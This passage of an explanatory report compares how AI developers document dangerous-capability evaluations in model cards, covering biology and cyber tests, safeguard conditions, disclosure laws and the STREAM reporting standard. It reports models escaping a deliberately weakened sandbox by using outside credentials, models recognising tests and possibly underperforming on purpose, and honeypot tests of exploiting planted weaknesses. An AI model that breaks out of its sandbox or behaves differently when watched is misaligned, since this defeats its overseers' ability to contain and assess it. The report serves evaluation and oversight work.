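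A long card can also cover an important subject only briefly. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted the pages on different subjects in the Claude 4 card. The card's 122 pages included 36 on the most severe risks and 29 on alignment, but only two on outside evaluations.

### Biological tests in three cards

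For the Fable 5.2 card, Anthropic had people attempt difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths, with 16 hours to finish. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Fable 5.2's help, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

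These figures depend on people's guesses about how they would have done without the model. A control group without the model would give a firmer human baseline, but would cost more and take longer. Teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the exercise may have understated what the model could do with better software and tools.

OpenAI tested different skills. In one new test, Bio-Probe, the model reads a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics shared with OpenAI. The model can't have seen these results in training, which is a strength of the test, but 21 is a small number. In another test, an outside company, Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated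 laboratory. Bio-Probe measures how well the model predicts experimental results, the Sequitur test measures how much laboratory work it can do alone, and Anthropic's exercise measures how much it helps people. A model could easily rank first on one and last on another.

The companies do report some tests with the same name. Anthropic's September card and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) both include "AAV capsid packaging prediction". AAV is a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and the test concerns whether altered versions of its shell can still carry DNA. To compare the results, a reader would still need to know whether the two companies used the same sequences, allowed the same number of attempts and scored the answers the same way.

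Even a single report can cover elicitation unevenly. Google's Argon report has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for biology. Its biology chapter does have a section on whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

The companies set different thresholds, and they also differ in how they use scores to decide whether a model has reached one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that decide whether a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level from those that are only informative. Anthropic weighs all the evidence together. Mowshowitz agrees with its verdict that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it. Google concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without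 safeguards, was approaching its first biological threshold.

Google's wording is the most cautious, but that doesn't mean Argon is the most dangerous of the three models. A company may be unable to rule out a risk because its model is very capable or because its tests are weak.

An unclear rule gives a company more room to discount an inconvenient score. In a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had written down beforehand what it would do with a high score.

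### What testers mean by switching safeguards off

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing only with safeguards doesn't show how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed them, and testing only without them doesn't show whether they work. A weak model can also look safe behind poor safeguards, and the developer may then rely on the same safeguards for a stronger model.

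When a model card describes a test as having "safeguards off", it can mean two different things, because developers use more than one layer of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run classifiers around it. A tester can turn off the classifiers but leave the training in place, or use a special version of the model that was never trained to refuse.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, compares versions of the same model with different layers of safeguards removed. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. The versions with every safeguard on always refused, but testing only those would not have shown that almost all the refusals depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem,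 OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

Anthropic's terms are confusing too. The summary of its September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but ten pages later the card describes Mythos as having none. Anthropic used another version, called "helpful-only", for the influence test. If Mythos still refuses or blocks some requests, its scores are a lower bound on what the model can do.

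In cybersecurity, too, it can be unclear whether models were tested with their safeguards on. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test on 1,829 known security flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If Mythos kept some of its safeguards, the gap in ability could be larger than this difference of 8.3 percentage points.

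### One benchmark, several conditions

ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards. Anthropic used it to measure how well its models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI also used some of the harder problems to see whether GPT-6 Astra would decline to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted to tempt it. A high success rate in Anthropic's test is evidence of danger, while a good result in OpenAI's honeypot test means that the model did not exploit the planted weakness. Comparing the two results would mean comparing ability with restraint, even though both come from the same benchmark.

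Differences in tools can matter as much as differences in purpose. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the companies' cyber tests. One developer gave its model a version of Linux made for security work, with the standard tools for breaking into systems. Another combined short hacking puzzles with five simulated networks of light to medium difficulty. A model that solved most of the puzzles might still fail on a network, where it has to plan over many steps.

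The settings for how long a model may reason also vary. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares Grok at the "xHigh" setting with rivals at "Max", but on one coding benchmark it gives Grok's score at "high" instead. These labels come from different companies, so "xHigh" for one model may use more or less computing than "Max" for another.

Companies also often copy their rivals' scores. Anthropic generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or public leaderboards, and Google did the same for some comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro. This saves rerunning every test, but a table that appears to report one experiment may combine results from several. The choice of comparison can also make a model look better. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

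Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, a problem that even identical test conditions would not solve. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any of its other recent models, according to Help Net Security. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Argon was much more aware than earlier Gemini models. Two models with the same score could therefore behave quite differently in normal use. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

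### What the systematic comparisons found

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), written for the Free Systems newsletter, is the largest recent comparison of the cards themselves. It covers 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words, or roughly 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. It gives an average of 30,700 words for system cards, which must leave out the shorter documents, because 22 cards of that length would total about 675,000 words.

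Some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Two companies can each publish long tables of results and still have very few tests in common. When they use the same benchmark, they may use different subsets of its questions or different software around the model. Several well-known benchmarks have also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and switching to harder ones makes it difficult to compare new models with older ones.

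Campsie and colleagues wanted to fit the most useful evidence onto trading cards, so they chose a few facts about each model. Because they did not grade the model cards for completeness, their work is better evidence of how much the model cards vary than of which developer discloses most.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, including its training data, the computing power it used, its tests and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

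The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 index added new companies and used more demanding questions. The gap between companies in the same year is better evidence, but it is still a poor measure of danger. IBM earned its score by being open about models well behind the frontier, and a developer could score well while disclosing little about biological weapons.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and publishing reports on significant new models. To test whether the companies had kept these commitments, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 indicators in 2025 and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

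OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average company scored only about half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. A company with excellent security could have scored zero by not disclosing it, so the low scores are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

### Late and missing cards

The commitment to publish reports did not set a deadline, which soon caused a dispute. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a card until mid-April. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a similar rule for the fuller technical report, which Google publishes once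 per model family, after general release.

A company has good reasons to try out a model before writing its final documentation, but the public is exposed to the model's risks as soon as people can use it, whatever the company calls the release. The rule also lets a developer postpone the card by continuing to label the product "experimental".

OpenAI gave a different reason in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a card. It said the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one. That may have been a fair judgement, but the card would have contained the evidence for it.

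xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks later, on August 20. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. That is right only if "extensive" excludes the earlier cards, since xAI had been publishing them for a year.

California's SB 53 now requires developers, from January 2026, to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, so the law may not have required many of the cards that Anthropic published, and a less forthcoming company with equally efficient models could publish nothing.

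Gemini 4 Argon shows how staged releases can make a model's release date unclear. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity partners on September 30. Google's safety chiefs publicly explained their approach on October 13, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). A short delay in reporting matters less when only vetted defenders have the model, but a reporting rule should still specify which stage the deadline is counted from.

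Even when a model card is published on time, outsiders have little time to act. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and to a revised version on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. SecureBio had reported the refusal problem early enough for OpenAI to fix it, but a serious problem that appeared only in the final report would have forced OpenAI to rush a fix or delay the launch. The public got the card on release day, when it was too late to object.

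### The case for letting developers choose their tests

A developer knows its model best and may find dangers that no committee has thought of. OpenAI created EUREKA-Bench, another of its new biology tests, because scientific creativity might lead to threats that are "hard to anticipate". Models must invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and the test scores originality separately from accuracy. A set of tests based on a fixed list of known dangers would probably not include this one.

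Incidents also change what is worth testing. OpenAI's September card includes tests of whether a model looks for messages from other agents or responds to messages it was not meant to engage with. OpenAI also explains how the honeypot test relates to the Hugging Face break-in. A standards body that had agreed on its list of tests in the spring would have had to reopen it in July.

But a developer that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones that make its model look bad, and outsiders can't see what is missing. The best arrangement is probably a small set of compulsory tests that the standards body updates often, with developers free to add their own. Developers would have to report the conditions for both kinds of test in the same way, which proposals such as STREAM and Evaluation Cards aim to achieve.

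The body could also run one developer's best tests on every company's models. Anthropic has built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most can be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials placed outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These results are useful evidence of Anthropic's progress, although the newest model was also the most suspicious of being tested. But they don't show whether GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would do better. To find out, Anthropic would have to share the scenarios with the body, which could then run them on all three companies' models under the same conditions.

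## Writing a common reporting standard for model cards

Almost any document would satisfy an instruction to "publish a model card". A requirement to "describe elicitation" is only slightly more specific, because one reader would accept a sentence saying the testers tried several prompts, while another would want to see the prompts. For both readers to reach the same verdict, a standards body would have to break each requirement into questions with checkable answers and decide in advance what counts as an answer.

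The most detailed attempt at a common standard so far is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It covers how to report benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, which are sets of questions or tasks on which developers score a model. It does not fully cover studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or exercises in which people try to get dangerous answers out of the model.

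### STREAM's six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the card must state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
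| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, how much better the model may soon do, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

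Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and three others apply only when a model does. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria.

On each criterion, a card gets one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. To meet the minimum for a human baseline, a card must give the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also explain how the developer recruited them, since experts from a single laboratory may all have the same blind spots. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card good enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion.

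The information must also be in the card itself. If a benchmark's paper reports human scores but the developer leaves them out of the card, the card fails that criterion. This saves readers from having to search for the information, but a standards body that adopted the rule would have to decide whether a short card and a separate safety report, such as Google's, count as one document.

STREAM began as a checklist by one of its authors. The three lead authors each expanded it, merged their drafts, and revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model cards, and the authors clarified the wording after their feedback. The authors had already replaced vague questions with narrow ones. For example, a reader checks whether a card gives the experience of the people who wrote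 the test questions and whether anyone independent reviewed the answers, rather than whether it describes how the test was developed.

### One criterion applied to a real card

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM did.

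The o3 card included a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One STREAM criterion concerns the format of the answers. To meet the minimum, a developer must state the format, and OpenAI stated that the model chose one answer from several. For full credit, a developer must also point out and justify any departure from the test designers' recommended method. SecureBio, which designed this test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer.

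The test format changed how o3 compared with an earlier model, o1. Both scored 59% in the easier format, so o3 seemed no better at virology. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it. A standards body should therefore date each version of its rules and judge a card by the version in force when the developer ran the tests.

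For most of the evaluations, two of the three authors scored the card separately and noted the passages that supported each score. All three then discussed the differences and settled a few by majority vote. They also sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. Even so, they found some subjective judgement unavoidable. STREAM asks developers to report how often their graders agreed, and a standards body should also publish how often its own scorers agreed before discussing their scores.

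None of the three cards came close to meeting all the criteria. For one benchmark, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and for another it met 8 of 22. The Opus 4 card met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19. No card gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

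A developer that copied the best practice from each card could have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but not human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Developers have published longer cards since then, so these counts are weak evidence of how the companies compare today.

### What three other designs add

STREAM has few questions about the testers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed reporting who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on what the auditors examined (1.25) and much lower on access (0.35) and on the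 auditors' selection and pay (0.15). None of the reports specified what would make the results out of date, such as further training of the model.

A description of test conditions can be very short. In its 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio wrote that it had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. A reader learns from this that the testers had about a week and that the scores don't describe the product with its filter on.

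In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a form short enough to take in at a glance, with fixed columns for the ability, the benchmark, the scoring method and the scores. They filled it in for three models from public documents and wrote "N.A" wherever they found nothing. On the form for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, the sections on safety tests and outside risk assessments contain only "N.A", although Google's announcement had mentioned an internal safety review. Under EvalCards, developers should also provide a way to challenge a published claim, with a named team and a deadline for its reply, but none of the three models had one.

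The similarly named Evaluation Cards are mainly software. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and files each one in a hierarchy, from the benchmark family down to the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" comes from one part of a version called MATH-500. The software flags missing information but gives no grades.

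Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none.

Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looked even worse, with a median of 10.7% across 28 fields. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the collection that supplies much of this information. The median therefore partly reflects gaps in the collection.

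### The legal minimum

A common standard must require at least as much as the law does. California's SB 53 sets a low minimum. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this counts as the required report.

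The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be, so a sentence saying that the developer had tested for biological risk and found it low might be enough. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Unlike California's law, it gives a state financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new office in that regulator will write the rules. If the office's powers extend to the format of reports, New York could require a common form before Congress does.

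The final RAISE Act omits the third-party audit requirement in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

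The European Union asks developers for much more information, but most of it doesn't have to be made public. Its AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

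Under the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. In it, the developer explains how it assessed the risks, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whereas the three cards from spring 2025 included no example questions. But the public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

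| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk, presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Every developer of such a model |
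| Who gets the report | The public | The public | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |
| Content on tests | Summaries of risk assessments and results, and the role of outside evaluators | Close to California's | Methods, results, samples and the reasons for accepting the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
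| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. California's penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published nothing would not face it.

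California's SB 53 could give a voluntary standard some legal force. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer that wrote the reporting standard into its framework could therefore be fined for not following it.

### What CONSORT changed in medicine

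McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, as an example of a standard that helped an established field. Many trial reports used to leave out how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments, so a reader couldn't tell whether the healthier patients had ended up on the new drug. In 1996, a group that included researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, which lists what every report should contain. Hundreds of medical journals have since endorsed it.

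Endorsement alone seems to have helped a little. In 2012, Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published a review by Lucy Turner and colleagues of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist had more complete reports on 25 measures than journals that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Better journals may also have been more likely to endorse it.

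Enforcement made a clearer difference. Sally Hopewell and colleagues (2012) studied five leading journals after CONSORT issued a separate checklist for abstracts. In the journals whose editors enforced the checklist, the average abstract soon covered 1.5 more of the nine items studied. After 23 months it covered 5.4 items, about 50% more than the earlier trend predicted. The journals that didn't enforce the checklist showed no such improvement.

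CONSORT did much less to stop researchers from changing what they reported after seeing the results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five top journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, with the plans registered beforehand. The papers correctly reported an average of 76% of the planned main outcomes, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them. Under CONSORT, authors should disclose such changes. Goldacre's team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23.

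An AI standards body would have less power than a journal editor, because developers publish their own cards, but it could refuse to list a card as compliant until the developer filled the gaps. It would also need the developer's plan before testing began, so that it could check whether the developer later dropped a test or moved a threshold.

### Fixed fields, free text and blanks

Fixed fields work well for facts with short answers, such as the number of questions, the model version or the number of attempts. These answers are easy to check, and software can compare them across hundreds of cards. Fixed fields work badly for reasons and for warnings that nobody anticipated. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it had built one set of tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates did not represent ordinary use. A reader who saw only the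 error rates could wrongly conclude that the product was dangerous.

A fixed form can also turn missing information into a false statement. EvalCards have one column for scores achieved without worked examples in the prompt and another for scores achieved with any other kind of prompt. Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell which prompts the developers had used for many of the Qwen and Gemini scores, so they put those scores in the second column. Anyone who looked only at the table would assume that the developers had used one of those other kinds of prompt.

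A blank field is ambiguous too. "N.A" on an EvalCard means that the information was not available, but many readers would take it to mean "not applicable". A common standard should replace "N.A" with four answers: not done, not known, not applicable and withheld. A developer that did not run a human baseline would have to say so, and could use the free text to explain why.

### What a developer may withhold

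Some details of a biological test could help an attacker, and others would let developers train their models to pass it. Developers may also want to protect trade secrets. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

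STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a model card without losing credit if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and the card includes a statement from that organisation. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for prompts and other elicitation methods with commercial value. The developer would publish what it could, and the outside organisation would confirm that the testers had followed good practice.

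A standards body could combine the two rules by requiring, for each withheld field, a reason, a description of what is missing, and the name of an organisation that has read the original and considers the public version fair. The body should choose that organisation, for the same reason that it should assign auditors.

Developers should also withhold as little of each answer as possible. For example, they can black out the name of a virus in an example question and still show how hard the question is. A few fields should always be public, including the model version tested, the safeguards that were on and the dates of the test. These fields reveal little to an attacker or a competitor, and no one can interpret a score without them.

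### Who may change the list, and how often

The CONSORT checklist was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Frontier AI changes too quickly for gaps of 9 or 15 years, but if the questions changed every few months, readers could no longer compare a new card with last year's. One regular revision a year would be a reasonable compromise. The body could add urgent questions between revisions, as it might have done after the Hugging Face break-in, and drop them at the next revision if they hadn't proved useful.

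Ghosh and colleagues let any contributor propose a change to Evaluation Cards, and different groups then decide on it by consensus. Open proposals are a good idea, since outsiders often notice gaps first. Consensus is riskier for rules that bind companies, because a single developer could block a question. Developers should be able to propose questions and comment on them, but people with no financial tie to the developers should hold most of the votes.

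Before adopting a question, the body could ask pairs of readers to apply it to several existing cards, and rewrite the question if the two readers often disagreed. When the body replaced a question, developers could answer both the old and new versions for one year, so that readers could connect the two sets of answers.

### The risk of box-ticking

A developer can answer every question on a checklist and still have run poor tests. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a model card can meet STREAM even if the evaluations are badly flawed, because STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. The chemical industry's certificates for management systems had the same weakness. Filling in forms also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues point out that many auditors are already short of time.

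To keep the reporting burden small, STREAM asks mainly for things that a careful tester already knows. STREAM reports that a few sentences were enough for many answers, and its template lets developers describe their usual methods once for all their biological tests.

They also tried to make empty answers difficult. A developer can't answer the question about human baselines by writing that it "consulted experts", because the card has to include how many people took the test and what they scored. The hardest answer to fake is a threshold that the developer gave to an outside organisation before the test. If the model scores above it, the developer has to accept the result or explain in public why it changed its mind. A false answer can also be illegal, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made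 in good faith.

A single completeness score would encourage developers to answer the easy questions and skip the revealing ones. STREAM gives the same credit for stating the number of test items, which takes a few seconds, as for a full account of elicitation. The standards body would do better to publish a list of the questions each developer left unanswered.

### A sample entry for one evaluation

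The entry below combines STREAM's questions with Audit Cards' details about the testers and EvalCards' way to challenge the result. The developer, model, test and values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting standard | Version 1.0, in force from January 2027 |
| Model and version | Heron 3, version of February 26, 2027; identical to the released model except for the safeguards |
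| Test | LabFault, short-answer version; 120 questions, all used |
| Danger it relates to | A person with basic training gets expert help with failed laboratory work |
| Main limitation | The test covers written advice only and does not measure practical skill |
| Example question | "Cells died within an hour of a change of growth medium. What is the most likely cause?" Accepted answer: the new medium had the wrong salt concentration. Difficulty: about average for the test |
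| Answer key | Two biologists with PhDs wrote it; two others checked it and removed six ambiguous questions before the test was final |
| Grading | A separate model graded the answers; a biologist regraded 60 of them and agreed on 55 |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off; model not trained to refuse; no refusals in 600 attempts |
| Elicitation | Five attempts per question, highest reasoning setting, calculator but no web search, at most 50,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt |
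| Exact prompts | **Withheld.** They could help users get around the safeguards. The outside tester read them and confirmed that they followed good practice |
| Score | Average of 58% over the five attempts (95% confidence interval: 50% to 66%) |
| Score with all safeguards on | 4%, from one attempt per question; the model refused 113 of the 120 |
| Human baseline | 15 biologists with PhDs, recruited through three universities, averaged 41% (95% confidence interval: 34% to 48%); four hours each, with web search but no AI |
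| Score with web search | **Not done.** The developer ran out of time before release |
| Threshold set beforehand | Below 35%: strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. 35% or above: treat the model as having it unless further tests show otherwise. Filed with the standards body on February 12, 2027 |
| Conclusion | The model may give expert-level help. The developer applied its stronger biological safeguards |
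| Disagreements | One of four internal reviewers wanted to delay release until the test with web search was finished; the safety director overruled the reviewer |
| Expected change | Better tools could raise the score by 5 to 10 points within six months |
| Outside tester | Northfield Biosecurity, which the standards body chose and paid; it had the model from March 2 to March 13, 2027, and repeated the test on 40 questions |
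| Time to consider the results | 15 days, from March 17 to release on April 1, 2027 |
| When this entry expires | After any further training of the model, or on April 1, 2028 |
| How to challenge it | Online form; the evaluation team replies within 10 working days and publishes any correction |

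## Comparing model cards step by step

A reader with completed forms for two models could compare them line by line. Until developers use such a form, a standards body must work from cards that each company wrote in its own way. Suppose it wants to compare Heron 3, the model in the sample entry, with a rival, Plover 2. Both models, their cards and their results are invented.

### Fixing what is compared

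The standards body first notes which version of each card it is reading. The developer of Plover has revised the card twice since release and replaced some results. Real cards change too, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did, so two people who quote the same card a week apart can accurately give different numbers.

The body then notes which version of the model the developer tested and whether the safeguards were on. Heron 3 scored 58% on LabFault, the biology test, without safeguards and 4% with them. The body would learn almost nothing about the two models by comparing Heron's 4% with a Plover score from a test without safeguards.

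Computing effort is harder to match. Heron's developer allowed 50,000 tokens per attempt in its biology tests, and Plover's allowed 200,000. If a card gives scores at several limits, the body can pick one that both developers used. If not, it should work out which model the difference in limits favours. A lead for Plover might come entirely from its higher limit. But if Plover had scored lower despite the extra computing, the conclusion that Heron did better would be safer than if the limits had been equal.

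### Listing the claims

Next, someone copies each relevant claim word for word into a list, along with its page number. A typical entry might read, "Plover 2, third version of the card, page 61: solved 48 of 60 NetMaze tasks." NetMaze is a fictional hacking test.

Each row should hold one claim. If the developer writes that Plover solved 48 of 60 tasks and therefore poses no serious cyber risk, the score is a measurement and the conclusion about risk is a judgement, which might be wrong even if the measurement is sound. If a card's summary and body disagree, as they did in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, the list should include both versions.

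Software can do a first pass through a 300-page card, but a person should open every page the software cites. The exact wording also matters later, when an auditor checks whether the claim is true.

### Having two people read each card

Two people then read the Plover card separately. They go through 40 fields from the reporting standard, such as the number of questions in a test, and mark each one as reported or missing.

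| | Second reader: reported | Second reader: missing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First reader: reported** | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| **First reader: missing** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The two reviewers agree on 32 of the 40 fields, or 80%. One marked 27 fields as reported and the other marked 25. If they had placed those marks at random, both would have marked a field as reported about 42% of the time (27/40 × 25/40) and as missing about 12% of the time (13/40 × 15/40), so they would have agreed on about 54% of the fields by chance.

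Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that the readers could have achieved beyond luck:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The estimate is rough because there are only 40 fields, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

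Kappa can mislead people who see only the final number. Suppose both readers had marked 30 fields as reported and 2 as missing, and had split the other 8 evenly. They would still agree on 80% of the fields, but kappa would fall to about 0.22, because readers who mark nearly everything as reported would agree on most fields by chance. The body should therefore publish the whole table along with the kappa.

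A value of 0.56 is too low for a ranking based on the number of completed fields. The body should look at the eight disputed fields. Suppose the first reader missed an appendix covering the three fields that only the second reader marked as reported. The page numbers settle those at once. In the other five, the card has vague sentences such as "we used standard prompts", which the first reader accepted and the second did not. The question caused these disagreements, so the body should rewrite it and test it again. A third reader can decide the five fields for now.

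The Plover card reports either 25 or 30 fields, depending on whether a vague sentence counts as reporting a field. If the Heron card reports 28, that decision determines which card looks more complete.

### Sorting the results

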